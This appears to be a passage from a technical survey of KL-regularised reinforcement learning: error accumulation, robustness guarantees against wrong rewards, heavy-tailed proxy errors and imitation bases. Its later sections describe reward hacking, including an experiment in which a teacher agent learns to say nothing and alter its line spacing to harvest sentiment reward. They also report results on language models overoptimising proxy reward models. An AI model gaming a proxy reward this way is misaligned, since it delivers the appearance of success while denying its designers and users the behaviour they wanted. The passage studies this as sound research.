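Earlier guarantees with the fast rate contained H⁵ instead of H³, which is 10,000 times larger when H is 100. Squaring the error in the Q-values and summing it over H steps gives H⁴. This is still too large because it assumes the worst error at every step, while the Bellman equation links the errors in successive states. The remaining H³ comes from noisy transitions that the policy passes through repeatedly, since one wrong estimate then affects every visit. When Liu changed the test problem so that no state could occur twice, the loss grew only like H². Concentrating the samples on the transitions that matter most cut the loss by a factor of up to 2.6.

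The squared formula also applies to a learner with no data. With rewards between 0 and 1, soft Q-values lie between 0 and H, so guessing H/2 everywhere gives an error of at most H/2. Because the guess is the same for every action, the policy stays at the base and loses at most H³/(8τ), which is small when the temperature τ is very high.

Liu's theorems assume a finite table, known rewards and a simulator that can start from any state. They do not cover exploration or neural networks, where the learner's own behaviour determines which errors it can correct. They apply to soft values computed with an ordinary average over next states. Treating random transitions as if the agent controlled them instead requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with H/τ, because rare lucky outcomes dominate the averages.

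### Errors over repeated updates

A table with a falling learning rate averages out noise, but a neural network fits new targets in each iteration, and each fit brings a new error. Suppose each soft backup multiplies the existing distance from the correct values by at most γ, and the fit then adds an error of at most ε to each value. The distance can then build up to ε/(1−γ), which is 10 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Using a fixed base distribution doesn't change this limit, whatever the temperature.

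A moving base lets the errors cancel, because the policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far. Suppose one action's value is 0.1 higher than another's, and each update estimates both values with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A learner that acts greedily on its latest estimates picks the better action 53% of the time, however long it trains. With a moving base, the better action's lead in the sum after 800 updates averages 80, with a standard deviation of 40, so the better action is ahead about 98% of the time.

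Vieillard and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020. As Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate it, a policy that starts out uniform and pays τ per nat for leaving its predecessor satisfies, after k updates,

lost reward ≤ 2/((1−γ)k) × (‖e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ‖ + 2q_max + τγ log n)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the errors of the individual updates, the double bars stand for the largest absolute entry in the table, q_max is the largest estimated value, and n is the number of actions. The bound adds the errors before measuring the size of their sum, so positive and negative errors can cancel, whereas bounds for unpenalised methods add the sizes of the individual errors.

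The moving base has an advantage even if the errors never cancel. If every error is 0.1 in the same direction and γ = 0.99, the error term with a moving base stays at 20. Acting greedily on values that have accumulated an error of ε/(1−γ) can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ)², or 2,000. That bound is useless when rewards are at most 1 per step, because the discounted total can't exceed 100.

The drawback is slower learning, because the term with q_max shrinks only like 1/k. With γ = 0.99 and values up to 100, the term takes 40,000 updates to fall to 1, while about 1,000 ordinary backups would guarantee the same accuracy if there were no errors.

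For the errors to cancel, they must also average zero given everything that happened before. Kitamura and colleagues show what happens when they don't by adding artificial errors to value iteration on random 5-by-5 mazes. The errors were zero except at every hundredth update, when they took random values between 0 and 100. The policy kept oscillating at a low temperature, while at higher temperatures it reached the optimum, but much more slowly.

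Kitamura and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature according to the errors. At each update, they set it to a multiple of the current error or to slightly less than the previous temperature, whichever is larger. An estimate with a large error then gets a high temperature, which reduces its weight in the sum. The true error is unknown during training, so they substitute a running average of the largest prediction error in each batch. They report that neural networks trained this way learned stably even without the older copy of the Q-network that usually supplies the targets, whereas methods with a constant temperature oscillated widely or failed. However, random rewards cause large prediction errors even when the values are correct, so the substitute can overstate the true error.

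Early errors are another problem because the sum never discards them. An error of 10 in the first update still contributes 0.1 to the average after a hundred updates. Fox and colleagues compared G-learning in gridworld tests with other methods, including Ψ-learning, a close relative of moving-base methods. Ψ-learning assigns steadily worse values to inferior actions, so if early noise makes a good action look inferior, the algorithm has to undo a growing penalty. Ψ-learning did worse than G-learning on the problems with noisy costs.

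### Whether the errors really average out

Penalising distance from both an original base and the previous policy makes the policy depend on a weighted average of past value estimates, with less weight on older ones. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method with a uniform original base. If the penalty per nat is τ₀ for distance from the base and τ₁ for distance from the previous policy, an estimate from i updates ago has weight (1−c)cⁱ, where c = τ₁/(τ₀ + τ₁). Independent errors with standard deviation σ then average out to σ√((1−c)/(1+c)), which is 0.12σ for τ₀ = 0.03 and τ₁ = 1. When c is larger than γ, the averaging slows convergence because old estimates lose weight more slowly than the backups correct them.

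Davey and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of the same method favoured having no penalty for moving away from the previous policy. That analysis assumed only that the errors had a maximum size, so the errors could be the same at every update, and averaging can't remove an error that repeats.

Computing the policy exactly requires every past Q-network. Most programs train a single network to imitate their weighted sum, which introduces further errors. Davey and colleagues instead keep the last M networks and evaluate them in parallel. They tested this on five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs per setting and game. Overall performance rose almost steadily with M, and with 300 networks it was practically the same as with all of them. With M = 1, the method has no penalty for leaving the previous policy and becomes a version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions. This version was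 sometimes unstable, and its performance could collapse. On one game, going from 1 network to 300 increased training time only from 9.6 to 10.5 hours.

These results fit the averaging explanation but don't establish it, because a larger M also makes the policy change more gradually, which could stabilise training even if no errors cancelled. There is also good reason to doubt that the errors cancel, since each Q-network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on much of the same data, so successive errors are likely to be similar.

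Davey and colleagues measured the errors directly on small control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They divided these tasks into a finite number of states so they could compute the exact Q-values. A neural network learned the values with 5,000 gradient steps per iteration, and the policy update was exact. In each iteration, they compared the largest entry in the weighted average of past errors with the largest entry in the latest error. Over 50 runs, the first fell below the second as training went on.

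So some cancellation does occur with a real network. The experiment, in the paper's supplement, covers small problems with exact policy updates. It compares errors in the values, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement on the Atari-style games came from averaging.

### Two critics and longer targets

Soft actor-critic has no penalty for leaving the previous policy. The version Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 instead counters overestimation by training two critics and using the smaller of their estimates, both in the targets and when improving the actor. If each critic has independent noise σ, the smaller estimate for a single action is too low by 0.56σ on average. When the action with the highest estimate is chosen from ten equally good ones, using the smaller estimate for each action reduces the upward bias from 1.54σ to 0.67σ.

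The values would thus end up too low if the noise did not affect the actor, and still too high if the actor fully exploited it. Real actors fall between these cases. As with the unbiased temperature, some degree of caution would remove the bias, but two critics supply a fixed amount regardless of how much is needed.

Taking the minimum lowers the value estimate only to the extent that the critics' estimates differ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimate for a single action falls by only 0.18σ on average. Both critics learn from the same stored transitions and targets, so they can easily make the same errors. Their estimates often differ most for actions with little data, so the minimum lowers those estimates most and steers the policy towards actions with more data.

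*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to reduce the critic's errors. It compared soft actor-critic with six variants on fourteen simulated tasks, half of them with continuous actions. The study included about 27,000 training runs, with the settings of every variant drawn at random from a range around values tuned for the original algorithm. The comparison therefore shows how often a method works, as well as its best performance.

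Two variants learned soft advantages, which are soft Q-values minus their average under the policy in the same state, but neither did better than soft actor-critic in the tests. The idea is plausible because the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in a state. If those values are all near 100 and differ by 0.1, a 1% error in a Q-value is about ten times the difference, whereas a network that represents the difference directly might resolve it.

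Both advantage variants also used one critic instead of two. On the continuous tasks, one had a lower best score than soft actor-critic, and the other had a similar best score but was more sensitive to its settings. The weaker variant was also handicapped by learning state values from old actions without correcting for changes in the policy. Kleuker and colleagues didn't test the effect of a second critic separately, so these results are weak evidence about what taking the minimum of two critics contributes.

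Longer targets helped on continuous tasks. An n-step target multiplies the critic's estimate by γⁿ instead of γ, so if each fit adds an error of at most ε, the accumulated error is at most ε/(1−γⁿ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 3.6ε with n = 32, compared with 100ε for one-step targets. But each fit may have a larger error, because a longer target contains more random rewards and old data bias it.

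The best variant used λ-returns, which mix targets of different lengths, computed from stored segments of experience. It did not correct for the actions having been chosen by older policies. On the continuous tasks, a larger share of its runs reached any given score than with any other method, and its best score was the highest on five of the seven tasks. On the discrete tasks, no variant improved on soft actor-critic. Schulman and colleagues had identified the bias that old data introduces into multi-step targets, but on these continuous tasks it evidently did not outweigh the benefits.

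It is less clear that the length of the targets was responsible. Within the ranges that Kleuker and colleagues tried, neither using segments longer than 32 steps nor giving longer targets more weight brought a consistent gain. Reusing stored segments did bring a consistent gain, even at 32 steps, but the variants that reused data also had larger batches and a different update schedule. Kleuker and colleagues credit the combination rather than any single part.

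## What the penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

Value estimates can also be wrong because the reward is wrong. A designer may have written it badly, or a model may have learned it from too few human judgements, and more training on the same reward doesn't correct either mistake. The KL penalty offers some protection. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty also achieves the highest worst-case reward when an imaginary adversary sees the policy and then changes the rewards within certain limits.

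### The guarantee for one choice

Let r(a) be the reward used in training and Δr(a) the amount by which it exceeds the true reward, so that the true reward is r(a) − Δr(a). A positive Δr is an overestimate. The limit on the adversary is

Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

The true rewards that satisfy this limit form the protected set. For each of them, and for any policy π,

E[r − Δr] ≥ E[r] − τ KL(π‖π0), with a drawn from π

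The left side is the reward the policy really earns, and the right side is its penalised score in training. The proof treats Δr as if it were the value Q. Since no policy's penalised score can exceed the soft value,

E[Δr] − τ KL(π‖π0) ≤ τ log Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ)

Under the limit, the sum is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. E[Δr] is therefore at most τ KL(π‖π0), and subtracting it from E[r] gives the guarantee.

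The penalty equals the most that errors within the limit can take away from the policy's expected reward. The proof works for any policy, but the Boltzmann policy has the highest guaranteed reward because it maximises expected reward minus the penalty.

### Why the worst case makes every action equal

The policy loses the full amount τ KL when Δr(a) = τ log[π(a)/π0(a)]. For the Boltzmann policy, this is Q(a) − V, and in a one-step problem Q is just r. The three-action example at τ = 1 has a soft value of 1.446, which gives these worst-case rewards:

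| Action | Base probability | Policy | Reward in training | Worst-case reduction | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.448 | 1 | −0.446 | 1.446 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.505 | 2 | 0.554 | 1.446 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 3 | 1.554 | 1.446 |

The adversary lowers the rewards of the two actions that the policy takes more often than the base does. It has to raise the reward of action 1 to stay within the limit. The average reduction over the policy's choices is 0.153, which equals the penalty.

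Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that the worst-case rewards always make the optimal policy's actions equally valuable. When every action is worth 1.446, every policy earns 1.446. The adversary can therefore limit any other policy to 1.446 by keeping these rewards, and it may be able to push that policy lower with reductions aimed at it. The Boltzmann policy earns at least 1.446 under every protected reward, so no policy has a better worst case. The Boltzmann policy and the worst-case rewards form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

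A policy that takes each of the three actions a third of the time is not optimal. In its worst case, the actions are worth 1.742, 1.861 and −0.507, for an average of 1.032. Action 3 is then worth less than the others, so the policy can raise its guaranteed reward by taking action 3 less often. Whenever the worst-case rewards are unequal, moving some probability from a worse action to a better one improves the guarantee.

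### From one choice to many

Ortega and Lee's game covers a single decision. Their adversary can reduce the reward by any amount, but each reduction adds to the agent's payoff a term that grows exponentially with the size of the reduction. The adversary's best reductions are Q − V plus a constant, τ log τ, which is zero at τ = 1.

The guarantee extends to many steps if the limit holds in every state. The average overestimate in each state is then at most the penalty there, so the total is at most the sum of the penalties over the states the policy visits. In the left-right example, the penalties along each path are exactly these worst-case reductions, which is why every path was worth 0.79 under path consistency.

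Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a more general result. It covers any concave objective defined on how often a policy visits each state and action, including imitation of an expert and pure exploration with no reward. The policy that maximises such an objective is also an optimal policy, in the ordinary unpenalised sense, for some worst-case reward. Under a further condition, which the entropy bonus satisfies, that reward has the form

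r′(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

However, being optimal for this reward is a weak recommendation, because every policy earns the same on average, as a step in Husain and colleagues' proof shows. When an agent collects r′ along a path, the values of the intermediate states cancel on average, leaving only the value of the starting state. The useful part of the result is the lower limit on what the policy earns under other rewards.

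In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) turned the penalty on the adversary into the explicit limit above and described the protected set for KL and several related penalties. They also computed the worst case for a small grid world in which the agent received 5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping into water, with a discount factor of 0.99. They trained value tables at several temperatures, using a uniform base distribution, and calculated τ log(π/π0) for every move.

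In the square to the left of the goal, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving right and raised the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. At a low temperature, the policy was almost deterministic and withstood only small reductions in reward. At a high temperature, it withstood much larger reductions, but its penalised score was lower. Under the changed rewards, all actions in a given state had equal value, which confirmed that the policies were optimal. The researchers calculated the changed rewards from the policies themselves, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it on independent errors.

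Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, starting from the errors a designer wants the policy to withstand and deriving the matching penalty, which is the largest loss those errors can cause. They also show that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, converges at the same rate with or without this protection.

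The later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), includes the case where the designer assumes that the squared reward errors in each state add up to at most c². The penalty is then c times √Σπ(a)². It also favours random policies, since it is c for a deterministic policy and c/√n for a uniform policy over n actions. The resulting policy is not a Boltzmann policy, but the designer knows in advance which errors it can withstand.

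The same penalty can correspond to different protected sets. For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues use a smaller set than Brekelmans and colleagues do, requiring that no action's true reward fall short of the training reward by more than τ log(π/π0). In the three-action example, every action must then truly be worth at least 1.446, so any policy would earn at least that much. This set excludes the training reward even when it is correct, because action 1 is worth only 1. Brekelmans and colleagues' set includes the correct reward, and within it a large underestimate of one action's reward can offset an overestimate of another's.

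### Whether a stronger penalty protects against more errors

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the maximum-entropy objective produces policies that are robust to a set of changes in the reward. In an appendix, they concluded that raising the temperature shrinks this set, which they called somewhat surprising. Brekelmans and colleagues concluded that raising the temperature enlarges it.

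The disagreement comes from the constant τ log n that separates the entropy bonus from the KL penalty with a uniform base. Eysenbach and Levine's limit has no base probabilities:

Σ exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

Every term in the sum must be at most 1, so no true reward can be lower than its training reward. The set excludes the case where the training reward is correct, because the sum is n when Δr = 0. If all n errors are equal, each true reward must exceed its training reward by at least τ log n. This minimum gap grows with the temperature, so the set shrinks as the temperature rises.

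The guarantee for this odd set is the maximum-entropy score, which is equally odd. In the uniform version of the three-action example, that score was 3.408, more than any action is worth, so a policy can be sure of earning it only if the true rewards are higher than the ones it trained on. Subtracting τ log n from the score gives a value the policy does reach under the training reward. The protected set is then the one with base probabilities.

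With the base included, the limit requires τ log Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/τ) to be at most 0. This expression is the soft value of the errors. It falls from their maximum to their average under the base as the temperature rises, so a higher temperature always enlarges the set of allowed errors. The limit allows no overestimates near zero temperature, while at very high temperatures it requires only that the errors average zero or less under the base.

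It also lowers the guaranteed reward. Suppose that in the three-action example, with its original base, the true reward of action 1 is 0.5 higher than in training and that of action 2 is correct. The protected overestimate of action 3 then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Largest protected overestimate of action 3 | Guaranteed expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.85 | 1.322 |
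| 1 | 3.35 | 1.446 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.610 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 2.540 |

At a temperature of 10, the policy can withstand a very large error in the reward for action 3 because it hardly ever takes that action. But its guaranteed reward is little more than the 1.310 that the base distribution earns under the training reward.

### When the environment changes

Eysenbach and Levine extended the guarantee to environments that respond differently from the one used in training. Suppose each episode has T steps, all rewards are positive, and the next state has probability p in training but p̃ in reality. The expected total reward in the real environment equals an average over training episodes, with each episode weighted by the product of its ratios p̃/p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which leads to

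log(real total reward) ≥ log T + E[Σ ((1/T) log r − log(p/p̃))]

The inner sum runs over steps. The term log(p/p̃) enters the formula just as a reduction in reward would, so the argument for wrong rewards limits it too. Let D be the size of the change in the environment. For each state along a training episode, it adds up p/p̃ over every action and next state and takes the logarithm. D is the expected total of these logarithms over an episode. Then

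log(real total reward) ≥ log T + E[Σ ((1/T) log r + H(next state) + H(action))] − D

Apart from log T and D, the right side is a maximum-entropy objective at temperature 1. Its reward is 1/T times the logarithm of the original reward, plus the entropy of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine call this reward pessimistic because the logarithm makes low rewards count heavily. For a given D, more randomness in the actions raises the guaranteed total, unless it lowers the logarithms of the rewards by more.

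The printed theorem omits the subtraction of D because the proof replaces a limit on D with a penalty and drops a constant. In a problem with one state, two equally likely actions and a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, D is 10 log 2. The corrected formula guarantees a total reward of 10, which is exact. Without subtracting D, it would guarantee 10,240.

The corrected guarantee is still hard to use. It applies to the original reward only if the agent trains on the pessimistic reward, and computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the environment is in each state. If the randomness is the same everywhere, its entropy is a constant and the designer can ignore it.

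D is also an unusual measure of change. In an example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine note that the penalty for changing the environment is infinite if the noise keeps its original variance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a simple shift of the next state unless the noise also widens.

Eysenbach and Levine tested maximum-entropy policies under changes that matter in practice. In one experiment, a simulated robot had 200 steps to insert a peg into a hole, with a reward of 100 for success and smaller rewards for progress. They trained one policy with an entropy bonus and another without, then used a search algorithm to find the most harmful displacement of the hole for each. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and at larger displacements both failed.

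The policy trained without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the maximum-entropy policy used many, some of which presumably still worked after the hole moved. This is good evidence that randomness can help with moderate changes, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, because the agent trained on the ordinary reward and nobody checked whether the displacements satisfied the limit on D. In a separate pushing task, the experimenters moved the puck partway through an episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger displacements.

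### Where the guarantee stops

Real reward errors can fall outside the protected set. Because the exponential is convex, the base-weighted average of exp(Δr/τ) can stay within its limit of 1 only if the errors average zero or less under the base. If the training reward overestimates some actions and underestimates none, the error is outside the set at every temperature. For example, if action 3 in the three-action example has a true reward of 0 instead of 3 and the other rewards are correct, the average at τ = 1 is 1.191, which is above the limit.

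A weaker guarantee still holds, because the proof works for any average if we subtract τ times its logarithm from the guaranteed reward. Here that lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.446 to 1.271, which is below the 1.28 that the base earns. The guarantee alone is therefore not enough to show that training helped, although the policy actually earns 1.457.

Even inside the protected set, the policy can earn less than the base. If action 1 is truly worth 3 instead of 1, and the other rewards are correct, the policy earns 2.50 and the base earns 2.71. The policy still exceeds its guaranteed 1.446, but training made it less likely to choose an action that was as good as any other. The guarantee is a minimum for the policy's own reward, not relative to the base or to the best policy for the true reward.

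The set of reward errors the penalty protects against also depends on choices unrelated to how the reward went wrong. In a single state, the base distribution and the temperature determine this set completely. Over many steps, Eysenbach and Levine apply the limit to an average over the states the policy visits, so changing the policy changes the set. Because the limit is on an average, an adversary can stay within it while making large changes to the reward in a few states.

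Experiments with wrong rewards have not tested the guarantee well either. Eysenbach and Levine compared soft actor-critic with methods without an entropy bonus on four simulated control tasks, and only soft actor-critic kept a high score under the worst-case reward. But that reward is r − log π, whose average is the expected reward plus the entropy. The test therefore measured essentially the same quantity that soft actor-critic maximises, apart from the weight on the entropy.

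Husain and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained soft actor-critic to swing up a pendulum after adding about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor states look better than they were. They measured the true reward over 1,000 episodes. A moderate entropy weight gave better results than none, but a weight of 1 was too high. They found a similar pattern on HalfCheetah after adding about 3 to every reward of 0 or less. There, a weight of 2.5 worsened performance. Both changes only raise rewards, so they lie outside the protected set, and something else must explain the benefit of moderate entropy.

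A designer with a trustworthy but expensive way to measure true rewards can check the limit by drawing actions from the base, measuring Δr for each and averaging exp(Δr/τ). But a rare overestimate can dominate the average. At τ = 0.05, an action with a base probability of one in a million and an overestimate of 1 raises the average from 1 to about 486, which lowers the guaranteed reward by 0.31. A sample of 1,000 actions would almost certainly miss that action.

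## When high estimates overwhelm the base

A large overestimate of an action's value can outweigh its low base probability. In the three-action example, action 3 has a base probability of 0.01 and a value of 3. Suppose its value is wrongly estimated as 8, while the other two estimates are correct.

| Temperature | Probability of action 3, estimate 3 | Probability of action 3, estimate 8 | Estimate that gives it a probability of one half |
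|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 19.7 |

At τ = 1 the mistake happens to raise the true expected value from 1.60 to 2.82, because action 3 is the best. But the policy depends only on the estimate, so if action 3 were truly worth 0, the same policy would have an expected value of 0.18, compared with 1.28 for the base.

The KL penalty protects against reward errors for which the base-weighted average of exp(Δr/τ) is at most 1. The error here is outside that set. At τ = 1, the average is 0.99 + 0.01 exp(5), or about 2.47, and the guaranteed reward falls by 0.91. At τ = 4, the average is 1.02, only just above the limit, and the guaranteed reward falls by 0.10.

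An action with base probability p receives more than half of the policy's probability when its estimated value exceeds the soft value of the remaining actions by more than τ log((1 − p)/p), where τ is the temperature. For p = 0.01, the required lead is about 4.6τ. Raising the temperature increases this lead, but at any fixed temperature a large enough overestimate can still exceed it. With millions of possible actions, the chance that at least one is overestimated by that much depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer.

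### Errors with heavy tails

Actions whose values are overestimated by x outweigh ordinary actions roughly when their base probability is above exp(−x/τ), where τ is the temperature. If the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, some errors will be large enough for this to happen at every temperature. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that for every positive s, exp(sx) times the probability of an error exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

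Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy earns as much proxy reward as one likes while staying as close to the base as one likes. They construct it as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t and separate the responses that score above it from the rest.
2. Raise the total probability of the high-scoring group to c/t, where c is a constant smaller than t.
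3. Keep the proportions within each group the same as under the base.

Every response in the high-scoring group scores above t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. If P(t) is the probability that a response from the base scores above t, the divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

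The following calculation uses c = 10 and two possible reward distributions, a power law with P(t) = 1/t³ and an exponential with P(t) = exp(−t).

| Threshold | Policy's probability of a high score | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 under the power law and by 10 under the exponential. The KL divergence from the base needed to achieve this rise falls to nearly zero under the power law but stays at about 10 nats under the exponential.

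If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base can't be much better than the base. Its proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while its true value stays close to the base's. The title of Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The construction reweights whole responses. A language model can do this one token at a time, but an agent in a random environment often can't. The policy version of the theorem therefore assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state.

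In the Boltzmann formula, the same problem appears as a diverging normalising constant, Z. Z is the average of exp(reward/τ) under the base distribution. For a heavy-tailed reward, both Z and the soft value, τ log Z, are infinite at every temperature. Since the soft value is the best possible penalised score, for any policy there is another that scores higher. Z can also be infinite for a light-tailed reward. For an exponential reward with mean 1, it is finite only if τ is above 1, whereas for a normally distributed reward it is finite at every temperature.

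The theorem shows that bad policies with high penalised scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, and the true value may grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the temperature to meet a target. Suppose a small fraction of a model's responses receive extreme proxy rewards. Under a cap, the model can make those responses more extreme only by making them rarer or by giving up quality elsewhere. Once the extreme rewards dominate the average, giving up quality elsewhere loses less proxy reward. This argument is informal, and they don't test it by training a model.

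A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant in practice if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

### When light-tailed errors are harmless

The result is the opposite if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value under the base. Write the proxy reward as v + x, where v is the true value and x the error. The exponential weight then splits into two factors:

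exp((v + x)/τ) = exp(v/τ) exp(x/τ)

Because v and x are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of v, so the policy's true values are distributed as if the reward had been correct. If the true value has no upper limit and Z is finite at every temperature, the average true value grows without limit as τ falls. This follows directly from the factorisation. Kwa and colleagues state it as a theorem, but the last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion.

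For example, suppose the true values and the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Reweighting by exp(reward/τ) raises the average of each by its variance divided by τ, so the average true value rises by 1/τ and the average error by 4/τ. The policy does improve, but the proxy reward overstates the improvement fivefold, and four fifths of the divergence from the base comes from favoring actions with higher errors.

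This result requires the error to be independent of the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every true value and have light tails. But at low temperatures, the policy almost always picks actions from the middle range, because the highest proxy rewards are there. The average true value of its actions can't rise above 1, even though far better actions exist.

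The contrast between heavy and light tails also appears without a KL penalty. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for selecting only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, the responses that exceed a very high threshold have an average true value no better than the base's.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Random samples provide little evidence about extreme scores, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling scores highly. The best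 string was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, yet raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

These measurements suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The measurements are of the reward rather than its error, which nobody could measure directly. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A model can therefore learn to exploit even a light-tailed reward, as many experiments have found.

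### A base that is unsure in new situations

A large overestimate of a wrong action's value is more dangerous when the base gives that action an appreciable probability. A base that imitates people can easily do so in an unfamiliar situation, because it can't determine what they would have done. Cohen and colleagues use this uncertainty to prove that a policy can pursue reward after an unprecedented event while its total divergence from the base stays limited.

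An example shows why the total penalty for departing from the base stays limited. Suppose the base imitates a teacher and assigns probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that the teacher leaves any given reply empty 1% of the time, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that the teacher has started to leave every reply empty. If the policy always leaves its replies empty, each one makes the second hypothesis more probable, so the base assigns a higher probability to the next reply being empty.

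| Empty reply | Base's probability of silence | Cost to the policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The total approaches log(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, and never exceeds it, however long the silence lasts. In general, if the base gives probability w to the hypothesis that the demonstrator will behave in some way from now on, the total for behaving that way forever is at most log(1/w). The idealised imitator gives short programs higher probability, so simple patterns have the lowest totals.

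Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base. They first tried a constant penalty per nat of divergence from the base, but couldn't find one that worked. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the penalty stopped the agent from learning. They then built a policy network whose total divergence over a conversation can't exceed a set limit.

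With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the teacher a reward of 0.5 each time. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't maintain it as reliably. In both cases, it used most of the budget on the first few replies, as in the calculation above.

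In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. Making conversations longer without raising the total budget reduced the divergence per token, but it did not make behaviour more normal. Empty replies were about as common as before for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent.

The experiment had only three successful training runs per budget, and its models are now old. It supports the part of the argument about simple patterns that incur little penalty for departing from the base, but the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event or find a sophisticated way to obtain reward.

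### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so there is a 0.3 probability that the imitator asks a person for help instead.

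If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Each density ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio to the demonstrator, so

KL(policy‖demonstrator) ≤ KL(policy‖imitator)

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted person too. It also can't take any action the person would never take.

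In exchange, the agent must sometimes stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, but possibly slowly. For example, a probability of 1/t^0.4 at step t would satisfy the theorem, and the agent would then ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

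Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might help, but it would have to include every important hypothesis. If all the models wrongly allow the same harmful action, taking the lowest of their probabilities doesn't remove it.

### What experiments with KL penalties have found

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high proxy reward by doing something the designer doesn't want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a widely used test for it in 2022. They treated one reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As the language models diverged further from the base, the true score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score.

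*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with newer models. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to predict these scores, then used the smaller models as judges to train language models.

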